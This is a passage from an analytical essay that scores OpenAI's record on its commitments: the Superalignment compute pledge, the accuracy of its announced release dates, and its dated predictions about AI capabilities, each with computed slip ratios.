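The 2023 announcement has wording that supports each side. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the team and, in the same sentence, dedicates the compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the compute to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects "many teams to contribute". Kwon was right that the compute was not promised to the team alone, and the critic later acknowledged the second wording and withdrew the claim that it was.

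His case for extending the pledge to AI safety as a whole was weaker. The announcement describes the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to address risks like misuse and disinformation. A reader would not expect those efforts to use up the compute set aside for superintelligence. The critic made much the same distinction, and still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute without giving it any schedule for getting more.

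"Safety" can cover much of what an AI company does. When OpenAI trains a chatbot on human preferences, the same training run makes the model more helpful and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. All, some, or none of that compute could be counted as safety work. With a broad enough definition, OpenAI could reach 20% without running any more experiments on how to control a system smarter than its makers.

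### What OpenAI still owes by July 2027

OpenAI may be able to meet the literal pledge with a small share of its compute, even this late. If OpenAI in the example gave superintelligence alignment 1% of its capacity every year, the total would be 40 units (1, 3, 9 and 27), twice what Reading B requires. At 2% a year, the total would be 80 units, the amount Reading A requires.

In the example, OpenAI could even have put no compute toward the pledge for three years and still met it in the fourth. The full 80 units would take about 3% of the fourth year's capacity, and the 20 units of Reading B less than 1%. A pledge tied to a past level of capacity gets easier to keep as the company grows. OpenAI's real growth may differ from the example, but it had commitments of more than 30 gigawatts by October 2025, so its July 2023 capacity is probably now a small part of the total.

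If Reading A requires a fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year, OpenAI can't make up for a first-year shortfall later. It could have avoided one only if other teams had used most of that fifth on superintelligence alignment, which seems unlikely when the team OpenAI called its chief bet was getting so little. If only the total matters, OpenAI can still meet the pledge in full.

The four-year total seems the fairer test, since OpenAI set no yearly minimum. On that basis the literal pledge is unresolved, and OpenAI will probably be able to say in July 2027 that it has used enough compute. It has been moving alignment work into the development of each new model, so it should have plenty of compute to count if it can show that the work was about superintelligence. But compute that arrives in the last year is less useful to a four-year research programme than the same compute in the first year,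 when the results can still guide three more years of experiments.

### What an outsider can check

To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, which projects it counts as work on superintelligence alignment, and how much compute those projects have used since. Kwon's answer to the senators included none of this.

The team's share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or computing power, especially if the team did get the oldest machines. If a company had 100 old chips and 100 new ones, each three times as fast as an old one, 40 old chips would be 20% of its chips but only 10% of its computing power. A fair count would measure computing power. The reported 1% to 2% could overstate the team's real share if the four sources were counting chips, though they may already have allowed for the difference in speed.

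In spring 2026, several of the people who could have answered these questions testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had accused them of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility during cross-examination, citing testimony from Murati and Sutskever, among others. Altman told the court he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

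According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is a reason to want evidence for the company's safety assurances, but it does not show how many chips the Superalignment team had.

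The trial's outcome also doesn't show whether OpenAI gave its researchers the computing power it had promised them. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But the case centered on OpenAI's duties as a former nonprofit, and OpenAI could have won it without keeping the pledge.

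OpenAI could settle the question without revealing much to competitors. An outside auditor could examine the records in private and publish the compute used for superintelligence alignment since July 2023 as a percentage of the compute OpenAI had secured by that date. The auditor would also have to publish the definitions of both quantities. Otherwise, OpenAI could report 20% in July 2027 and readers still wouldn't know whether it had kept the pledge under Reading A, kept it under Reading B, or kept a different promise.

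## How accurate were OpenAI's announced release dates?

Anyone can check whether OpenAI met a release date, whereas checking the compute pledge would take an auditor. OpenAI has mostly kept its dates for models it had already built, but its dates for new features and tools were much less accurate. OpenAI still had to assemble GPT-5 when Altman first estimated its release, and the model came out almost six months after that estimate.

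### Which statements count

The table below includes public statements in which OpenAI or Altman said when a named product would be released, if the wording and approximate date of the statement are known. When Altman changed an estimate, the table lists the old and new estimates in separate rows. A product's release date is the first day that at least some ordinary customers could use it.

Altman rarely names a day, so this section converts his phrases into days. "A couple of weeks" is 14 days, "weeks" is 14 to 56, "a few months" is 60 to 120, and "months" is 60 to 180. If he names a month or season, the deadline is its last day. A phrase with a range gives a range of slip ratios (actual time divided by announced time). A shorter limit for "weeks" would not change which products came out late.

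| Product | Time given | When | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Manager | "by 2025" | 7 May 2024 | No known release | At least 3.9 |
| o3-mini | Around the end of January | December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Too vague to score |
| o3-mini | "~a couple of weeks" | 17 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | "weeks" | 12 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
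| GPT-5 | "months" | 12 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| o3 and o4-mini | "probably in a couple of weeks" | 4 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | "in a few months" | 4 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | "Probably sometime this summer" | June 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Within the period |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | "In December" | 14 October 2025 | Shelved in March 2026 | At least 2.1 when shelved |

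This is a sample, so it can't be used to calculate a base rate. It leaves out two releases that OpenAI postponed, Advanced Voice Mode (a more natural way of talking to ChatGPT, demonstrated in 2024) and the 2025 open-weight model (which people could download and run themselves). The rows also overlap, since three of the ten are about GPT-5 and two about o3-mini.

Journalists' accounts of internal plans don't count as announcements, which mostly rules out the hardware device that OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's chief designer. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cited a report that the first product would be a speaker, due in early 2027. In July, Mendes's *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (2026) cited another report that OpenAI still planned to show the device in 2026 and release it in 2027. Court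 filings are firmer evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), they put shipping no earlier than February 2027, but they set no latest date, so even a 2029 release would be consistent with them.

### One date kept, one missed

OpenAI's o3-mini is a small reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. On a livestream in December 2024, Altman said OpenAI planned to launch it around the end of January, with the full o3 model shortly after. Quartz reported that outside researchers would test both for safety first. In a post on 17 January, Altman thanked those testers and wrote that OpenAI had "finalized a version" and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks*, 2025).

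OpenAI (2025) dated the release 31 January. The announced time was 14 days and the actual time was also 14 days:

14 ÷ 14 = 1.0

The December estimate, made about six weeks before the release, was also correct. As Altman had promised, OpenAI released o3-mini on the same day in ChatGPT and in the API, the service developers use to build on its models.

Media Manager is the worst case in the table. OpenAI described it in May 2024 as a tool that would let artists, writers and other owners of copyrighted work say which of their works could be used to train AI. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), the company wrote, "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025." Read strictly, "by 2025" means before 1 January 2025, which was 239 days after the announcement.

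Within a month, OpenAI made the date less definite. On 4 June, it told the US Copyright Office in its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024) that it planned to launch the tool "in early 2025" and offer it worldwide. In August a spokesperson said it was still in development. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reports that OpenAI had stopped mentioning the tool by the first week of January 2025, and quotes a former employee as saying, "To be honest, I don't remember anyone working on it."

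OpenAI does not appear to have released Media Manager since. From 7 May 2024 to 5 December 2026 is 942 days, so the ratio so far is

942 ÷ 239 = 3.9

and it is still growing. "By 2025" could also mean by the end of that year, which is how some people use the phrase. That would allow 603 days and bring the ratio down to 942 ÷ 603, or about 1.6. The letter to the Copyright Office makes this reading hard to defend, because it gave early 2025, and the end of March 2025 was 300 days from the date of the letter. On any of these readings OpenAI missed the date. Since it never announced that it was dropping the tool, the mark is "missed", though "abandoned" may be closer to what happened inside the company.

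### GPT-5

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people expected GPT-5 to follow. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said OpenAI originally intended a model called Orion to be GPT-5. OpenAI built Orion in the established way, with more data and a bigger model, but it never showed the across-the-board improvement people would have expected from GPT-5, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5.

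On 12 February 2025, two weeks before that release, Altman posted a roadmap, which the forum thread *OpenAI Roadmap and characters* reproduces in full. GPT-4.5 would come next and would be OpenAI's last model that did not reason step by step before answering. After that, the company wanted to unify its quick GPT series with its slower o-series, which does reason. GPT-5 would now be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", and OpenAI would no longer release o3 separately. Free ChatGPT users would get unlimited chats with GPT-5 at a standard level of intelligence, subject to limits on abuse.

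So OpenAI had changed GPT-5 from a model to a system. This was sensible, since ChatGPT's menu of models had become confusing and Altman said he hated it as much as users did. It also meant the release date now depended on different work. OpenAI had to make several existing technologies work together, rather than wait to see whether one very large training run had produced something good enough.

The software developer Willison (2025) recorded that Altman, when asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would be out, replied "weeks / months". The natural reading, used in the table, is weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5. Kahn took the whole phrase to be about GPT-5. If Altman meant that GPT-5 might be only weeks away, he was badly wrong, because even reading "weeks" as eight weeks would give a slip ratio above 3.

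GPT-4.5 arrived after 15 days. Only subscribers paying $200 a month got it at first, and Altman said others would have to wait until the following week because OpenAI was short of computing capacity.

The roadmap lasted 51 days. On 4 April, Altman announced a "change of plans" in a post preserved by Willison (2025). OpenAI would release o3 after all, along with a new small model, o4-mini, "probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes the reasons he gave in the post: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, had found it harder than expected "to smoothly integrate everything", and wanted enough capacity for what it expected to be unprecedented demand.

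In February OpenAI said GPT-5 was months away, and seven weeks later, in April, it said GPT-5 was still a few months away. A reader who took both phrases to mean about 90 days would have expected the release in mid-May after the first announcement and in early July after the second.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini 12 days later, slightly ahead of the new estimate. Altman had also said in December that o3 would come shortly after o3-mini. "Shortly" is too vague to score, but even if it allowed a full month, o3 would have been due at the start of March, about six weeks before it came out.

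In June Altman told the podcaster Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, that GPT-5 would come "probably sometime this summer", adding that he didn't know exactly when. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* reports that Mayne also asked whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a really good GPT-4.5. Altman said "Not necessarily", explaining that OpenAI could keep improving 4.5, "or at some point you could call it five".

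This makes it hard to say what a release date for GPT-5 referred to. Altman had a point, because OpenAI could now keep training a model after its release, so there was no longer an obvious moment when one version ended and the next began. But OpenAI also decided which model to call GPT-5, so it could have met almost any date by giving the name to whatever it had ready. The former employees' account suggests that it chose not to do this with Orion, which delayed GPT-5 but probably spared the company some embarrassment.

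GPT-5 came out on 7 August, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025). That was 176 days after the February roadmap and 125 days after the April change of plan. If the roadmap's "months" means up to 180 days, the release fell within it by four days. If April's "a few months" means up to 120 days, the release was five days late. The February estimate was vaguer, so its success doesn't show that Altman forecast better then than in April. The summer estimate was also right, but it came at most about ten weeks before the launch.

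The product matched the February description in part. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for hard ones, and a router, which is software that chooses between them. It lists the reasoning model as a successor to o3, which OpenAI had been selling separately for nearly four months. Once users reached their limits, smaller versions of the models answered instead. OpenAI said it planned to combine these abilities in a single model "in the near future". GPT-5 therefore counts as a system that combines OpenAI's technology, though a reader of the roadmap could fairly have hoped for something more unified.

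*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that the switcher malfunctioned at the launch, that performance graphs were misleading, and that OpenAI unexpectedly removed older models people relied on. Altman had named integration as one of the problems in April, and OpenAI had not fully solved it four months later.

### Why some dates held

The results in the table fit the explanation that OpenAI is punctual when the product already exists. It had finalised o3-mini when Altman said a couple of weeks, had demonstrated o3 in December, and was about to release GPT-4.5 when he said weeks. All three came out no more than a day or so after the earliest date his words implied. Neither the adult mode, a new feature, nor Media Manager, a new tool, was released. GPT-5, built partly from existing models that OpenAI still had to fit together, had a result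 between those of the two groups.

However, the finished models also had the shortest deadlines. Altman gave most of those dates about two weeks ahead, when a company has usually booked the announcement and written the blog post, so almost anyone in charge of the launch could easily predict its date. The adult mode had 78 days and Media Manager 239, which left far more time for something to go wrong. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of a finished product from the effect of a short wait.

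The December livestream allows a limited comparison, because Altman gave release times for two related models. The smaller one arrived six weeks later, as planned. The larger one, o3, wasn't released until April, although OpenAI had already demonstrated it. Part of the reason is that o3 wasn't really finished when OpenAI showed it. Altman said in April that the company had been able to "really improve on what we previewed", according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI had also decided in February not to sell o3 separately, then reversed that decision.

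Altman also chooses when to announce a product, and he may wait until he is fairly sure of the date. If so, his accurate two-week forecasts reflect good judgement about when to announce as well as good project management, but they are a poor guide to how accurate he is when he commits to a date early.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Computing capacity affected two of the releases in the table. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-4.5 because of it, and it was one of the reasons the company postponed GPT-5. Tom's Guide linked Altman's worry about demand to an image generator launched shortly before, which was so popular that OpenAI quickly removed it from the free version of ChatGPT. The table lists integration as a reason only for the GPT-5 delay.

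Safety testing affected release dates less than one might expect. Outside testers examined o3-mini before its release, and it still came out on time, presumably because OpenAI had allowed for the testing when it set the date. The clearest safety delay, which is not in the table, came in July 2025, when Altman postponed the open-weight model to run more tests. He had already postponed it once that summer. The caution was reasonable, since a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

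The two products that never arrived seem to have been delayed more by low priority. Altman said on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, when OpenAI would be checking users' ages more fully. Ekpotu (2026), in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, dates that post to 14 October 2025. Two weeks later, on the livestream about the research goals, Altman confirmed the month. OpenAI missed that date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again, without a new date, to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", as TechCrunch's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT's 'adult mode' again* quotes the company. OpenAI said it still believed in the idea, but "getting the experience right will take more time". TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* emphasized the other upgrades.

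Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors, and notes that OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, in the same week. OpenAI had announced the adult mode 162 days earlier, and Altman had allowed 78 days for its release, so the ratio had passed 2. There is no sign that the technology was the main obstacle, since a chatbot can write erotica without any scientific advance. OpenAI had named a month for the release before deciding whether it wanted to offer the feature and how to keep children out.

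Media Manager had a different problem because it would not have made ChatGPT any better. It would have helped copyright owners, several of whom were suing OpenAI, keep their work out of its models, and that might have helped OpenAI in its disputes with them. It was also hard to build. A lawyer quoted by PetaPixel called it ambitious and noted that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted material. But if the former employee remembers correctly, OpenAI had hardly tried to build it, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

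That should count somewhat in favour of the March 2028 goal. The automated researcher is central to OpenAI's plans, so the company's leaders are unlikely to forget it as they seem to have forgotten Media Manager. But Superalignment was also meant to be central, and OpenAI broke up the team within a year.

### Existing systems and future ones

A model's launch date normally comes after the hardest scientific work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Altman then acknowledged that the model had finished training long before, according to 梦晨 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (*奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布*). He also said that much more capable models were coming soon, which is too vague to score.

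According to the same article, the safety pause that OpenAI had imposed on some of its training that summer affected future models but not GPT-6 Astra, which was already trained. A safety problem of that kind can therefore delay the research behind later launches without delaying the next one. Anyone who judged the company's progress by its launches would not notice the delay for months.

When OpenAI announced the automated researcher in October 2025, it still had to discover how to make one, rather than test, polish and find chips for a finished system. The date was also about 29 months away, whereas the longest wait OpenAI announced for anything in the table was about eight months, for Media Manager.

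Media Manager is also the only product in the table that OpenAI said would need new science. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that the tool would "require cutting-edge machine learning research" and would be the first of its kind. It is therefore the product most like a research goal, and it has the worst result. A single neglected tool is weak evidence about a project that OpenAI cares about far more, but it is more relevant to March 2028 than o3-mini's perfect score, because OpenAI had already finished that model.

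## Which of OpenAI's dated capability predictions came true?

OpenAI could choose which model to call GPT-5, but it has less control over whether AI can beat a champion or prove a theorem. Its leaders have made predictions about such abilities since 2017. Most of the early ones came true late or not at all. Those made since 2021 have done much better, and one was far too cautious.

The earliest predictions come from emails to Elon Musk, who was then funding OpenAI. The emails were private, so the predictions are not dated goals in the strict sense. They became public through Musk's lawsuit and through OpenAI (2024), which released some of them to support its side of the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, who wrote most of them, was not writing for the press, but he had a reason to sound optimistic because he also asked for more chips and staff in his longest forecast.

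### Dota 2

Dota 2 is an online strategy game between two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero and sees only part of the map. OpenAI (2018) reported that its system made about 20,000 moves in a typical game, whereas a chess game usually ends within 40. The world championship, The International, took place every August in those years.

OpenAI began with a simpler, one-on-one version of Dota 2. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote, "We will solve the 1v1 version of the game in 1 month." OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) shows that by 8 July the bot had barely won its first game against a semi-professional. It beat the top one-on-one player on 10 August, and the next day it beat Dendi, a former world champion, on stage at The International. Reaching the goal took 60 days instead of 30, a slip ratio of 2.

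Sutskever's second estimate was more accurate. In an email of 20 July, included in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that the bot was on track to "beat all humans in 1 month" and that unconventional strategies no longer worked against it. The bot beat the best professionals 22 days later, about 0.7 of the predicted time. But it did not beat all humans. Visitors to the tournament played more than 1,000 games against it, and some won with odd tactics, such as luring its computer-controlled soldiers around the map until its tower fell.

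OpenAI next turned to the full game. In *Dota 2* (2017), it promised a team of bots without giving a date, but Greg Brockman told people to wait for the following year's International. In June 2018, the company said it aimed to beat a team of top professionals there in August, using a limited set of heroes, but added, "We may not succeed". In testimony to Congress that summer, OpenAI described the aim as merely playing against top professionals. The June announcement is the one to score because it required a win.

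The new system, OpenAI Five, consisted of five neural networks that learned by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against themselves every day. On 5 August it won a best-of-three match against players in the top 0.05% (OpenAI, 2018). But it lost both its games at The International, lasting 51 minutes against paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and 45 minutes against a group of Chinese stars (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). The Outline reported that OpenAI had scheduled a best-of-three, so the second defeat decided the match.

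These opponents were much stronger than the ones on 5 August. OpenAI had also dropped a rule that gave every hero its own indestructible courier to deliver supplies, which had let the bots attack almost constantly. The company thought the system needed more training and some bug fixes, and didn't blame the rule change for the defeats.

That diagnosis was largely right. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute. The researchers had initially expected to need new kinds of algorithm, but found that they mainly needed scale.

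OpenAI therefore met the goal seven and a half months late. Counting from Brockman's remark in August 2017, the win took 610 days instead of 385, a ratio of 1.6. Counting from the June 2018 announcement, it took 292 days instead of 67, a ratio of 4.4. The original statement is usually the fairer starting point, because restating a goal shortly before the deadline raises the ratio if the company then misses it.

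In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI planned a tournament for the first quarter of 2019, open to any professional team and played on the unrestricted game. The final match, against OG, took place two weeks after that quarter ended and allowed only 17 of more than a hundred heroes. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25, but the system wasn't learning the new ones fast enough to reach professional level in time. OpenAI abandoned the unrestricted version when it retired OpenAI Five from competition after the match.

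### Robots, theorems and other early forecasts

OpenAI was also trying to teach a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. In the June 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that within six months the hand would do at least one of solving the cube, spinning a pen, or rotating a pair of Chinese balls. By 20 July a simulated hand could solve the cube, and he wrote that the physical robot would do the same in September.

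OpenAI's robot hand didn't solve a Rubik's Cube until October 2019. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that a year after the success in simulation, the real hand could still only manipulate a block. The slip ratio is 4.7 for Sutskever's June estimate and 11.3 for his July one, so the success in simulation made his forecast worse. He seems to have assumed that most of the work was done.

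Researchers could not measure friction, elasticity and the other physical properties of the hand well enough to simulate them accurately. They eventually trained the networks in a huge variety of simulated worlds, changing such things as the cube's size and weight and widening the variations as the networks improved. A network that could handle all of these had a fair chance of working on the real hand. Even then, the hand succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest ones. The networks only had to turn the cube's faces, because an ordinary algorithm worked out which ones to turn.

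In December 2018 Altman told Musk to expect demonstrations of the cube, pen tricks and ball rotation in the first quarter of 2019. The announcement came in October, after 2.9 times as long as he had predicted, and included only the cube. By then OpenAI had worked on the problem for more than two years, and its estimates were still much too short.

Sutskever made his broadest forecast on 12 July 2017. He wrote that within three years "robotics should be completely solved", AI should have proved a long-standing unproven theorem, AI systems should consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test.

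Robotics was far from solved in July 2020 and still isn't solved. Three months after that deadline, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that the company made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that a lack of data had held the robots back. He still believed in the team's approach, but thought ending the research was best for a company trying to build AGI.

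The predictions about the theorem and the programming competitions both came true, but years late. An OpenAI system achieved a perfect score in a leading university programming contest in September 2025. That gives a ratio of at least 2.7, because one contest doesn't show that AI can do this "consistently", as predicted. AI had certainly proved a long-standing conjecture by October 2026, which gives a ratio of about 3.1, or somewhat less if an earlier and smaller result counts. The chatbot prediction is too vague to score. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to some outside developers a month before the deadline, and it could be convincing for a few exchanges, but most people would probably date convincing chatbots to ChatGPT in November 2022.

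Slower hardware progress than expected may partly explain the delays. Sutskever argued that researchers would find the right algorithms once experiments ran fast enough, and he expected AI hardware to get ten times faster every year for four to five years. At that rate, hardware would be 10,000 times faster after four years, but Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 was only about eight times as fast as its leading chip of 2017. Companies made up some of the difference by buying far more chips, but that took money OpenAI did not have in 2017.

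The same email said OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples" by the end of August. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system, such as a photograph of a cat that it labels as a computer. Eight days after the email, Sutskever reported that OpenAI had released an adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. Nobody has completely solved the problem yet. He had allowed 50 days, so the slip ratio is now at least 68.

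Brockman made a similar mistake about safety. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", in the next three years. Two and a half years after that deadline, OpenAI announced Superalignment because existing methods would not work on superintelligence, and gave itself another four years to solve the problem. "Broad strokes" is open to some interpretation, but the prediction was still wrong.

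### Microsoft's billion and the 2021 essay

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI expected to spend the money within five years. It almost certainly did, since Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. But that was a budget rather than a prediction about AI. Brockman said in The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* that OpenAI was "five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, away from a neural network as big as the human brain. He gave no date in the article for closing that gap, so his estimate can't be scored as a dated prediction.

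Altman was more specific in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and that within a decade they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions.

The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI scores this as incorrect, on the grounds that no system does the legal and medical work to a professional standard without human oversight, and that none works on an assembly line or serves as a general companion. But Altman didn't mention professional standards or working without supervision. The website also sets the deadline at 2025, although five years from the essay is March 2026 and the assembly-line part isn't due until 2031.

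The prediction came true on time. Well before March 2026, lawyers were using language models to review contracts and many people were asking ChatGPT about their symptoms. The advice was sometimes wrong, which is a serious problem for patients, but the essay set no level of quality. The prediction was not especially demanding, because a program could satisfy the wording long before anyone would want to rely on it.

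In the essay's next sentence, Altman predicted that AI would make new scientific discoveries in "the decades after that", which would be after 2031. Sutskever had expected AI to prove a long-standing theorem by 2020.

### Programmers, agents and robots

In February 2025 Altman told an audience in Tokyo that an internal OpenAI model ranked about 50th among the world's competitive programmers, and that the company might reach first place by the end of the year. Competitive programmers write code to solve difficult puzzles under a time limit, and automated tests mark their answers, which leaves little room for dispute about the results.

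That September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the finals of the ICPC, the top programming contest for university students. The best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The contestants are students, so this doesn't prove that the system was better than every programmer. In July, Przemysław Dębiak, a programmer who had helped build OpenAI Five, had beaten an OpenAI model into second place in a contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Contestants in that event look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve perfectly.

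The prediction still deserves to count as met. The ICPC result was a perfect score against some of the strongest young programmers in the world, and it came more than three months before the deadline. OpenAI made this prediction eleven months ahead. Sutskever's earlier forecast, made three years ahead, had put much the same milestone by 2020, which was more than five years too early.

Altman's prediction about agents is too vague to score. In a January 2025 post called *Reflections*, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps instead of just answering questions. Software companies did give them real work in 2025, mainly writing code. But Altman didn't specify which companies' output would change or by how much, so the prediction could look right at a start-up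 whose agents wrote most of its code and wrong at a large bank where little had changed.

*The Gentle Singularity*, an essay Altman published in June 2025, covered each year from 2025 to 2027. It said that agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, which was more a description than a forecast by June. It predicted that systems that could work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The 2026 prediction has come true. The 2027 prediction is unresolved and will be difficult to score, because factory robots have done such tasks for decades and Altman presumably meant something more flexible.

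The two minor predictions from the October 2025 livestream are also too vague to judge: a model dramatically better at writing than GPT-4.5, and "huge steps forward" within about six months. OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since then, but OpenAI didn't say how much improvement would be enough for either prediction to come true.

### The discoveries that came early

OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) nine days after announcing its research goals for 2026 and 2028. The company wrote, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." It was "pretty confident" that systems would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but acknowledged that it could be wrong. Altman had predicted much the same on the livestream.

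On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

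Many of these results may well be the very small discoveries that OpenAI had expected, but the Unique Games Conjecture is not one of them. It dates from 2002 and concerns puzzles with many variables and many rules. Each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can. This means that a fast method for doing so would give a fast method for thousands of other problems that researchers believe have none.

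The conjecture matters because many other results depend on it. Suppose someone wants to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A long-known fast method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and similar limits apply to many other optimisation problems. OpenAI released a proof on the same day as the manuscripts, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction, which would mean the model did more than combine known techniques.

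The second major result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables, so doubling the size means eight times as much work. Over several decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling the size means about 4.8 times as much work. In November it released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Andreas Maier described both steps in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and the exponent has a formal proof in Lean. The exponent describes very large tables, so the discovery won't necessarily make today's computers faster, but it answers a central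 question in the theory of computing.

The 2026 prediction was met, since a system that proves the Unique Games Conjecture is capable of a very small discovery. The 2028 prediction was also met, nearly 15 months before the start of that year. The first of these results arrived 334 days into the 786 days between the post and the start of 2028, a slip ratio of 0.4.

As forecasts, though, both were too pessimistic. Anyone who used them to plan for 2026 would have expected AI to help with minor results and been badly unprepared for October. OpenAI knew more than almost anyone outside the company about how fast its models were improving. Its post was also meant to persuade governments and the public to take that improvement seriously, so it had little reason to understate it.

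They may have been cautious, since a company attracts less ridicule for beating a modest forecast than for missing a bold one. They may also have expected progress to stay steady when it was about to speed up. In the post, they noted that AI had gone in a few years from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and they expected tasks lasting days or weeks "soon". It's easy to extend that trend and still underestimate what AI can do once it handles tasks long enough to include an entire proof.

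"Discoveries" also covers very different kinds of work. In the post, OpenAI hoped for faster progress in materials science, drug development and climate modelling, where testing a model's idea usually takes laboratory work or years of data. The Unique Games and matrix multiplication results needed neither. If OpenAI had all of science in mind, its forecast may have been reasonable on average and wrong mainly about mathematics.

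### Which predictions came true on time

The table sorts the predictions by the kind of work involved. A task counts as easy to check if a game result, an automated test or a proof can settle whether the AI succeeded.

| Prediction | Made | Mark | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Robot hand does one of three tricks | June 2017 | Late | 4.7 |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2017 | Missed | At least 3.1 |
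| Real robot hand solves the cube | July 2017 | Late | 11.3 |
| Robot-hand demonstrations | December 2018 | Late, cube only | 2.9 |
| Robots that do real-world tasks | June 2025 | Unresolved | |
| **Digital, easy to check** | | | |
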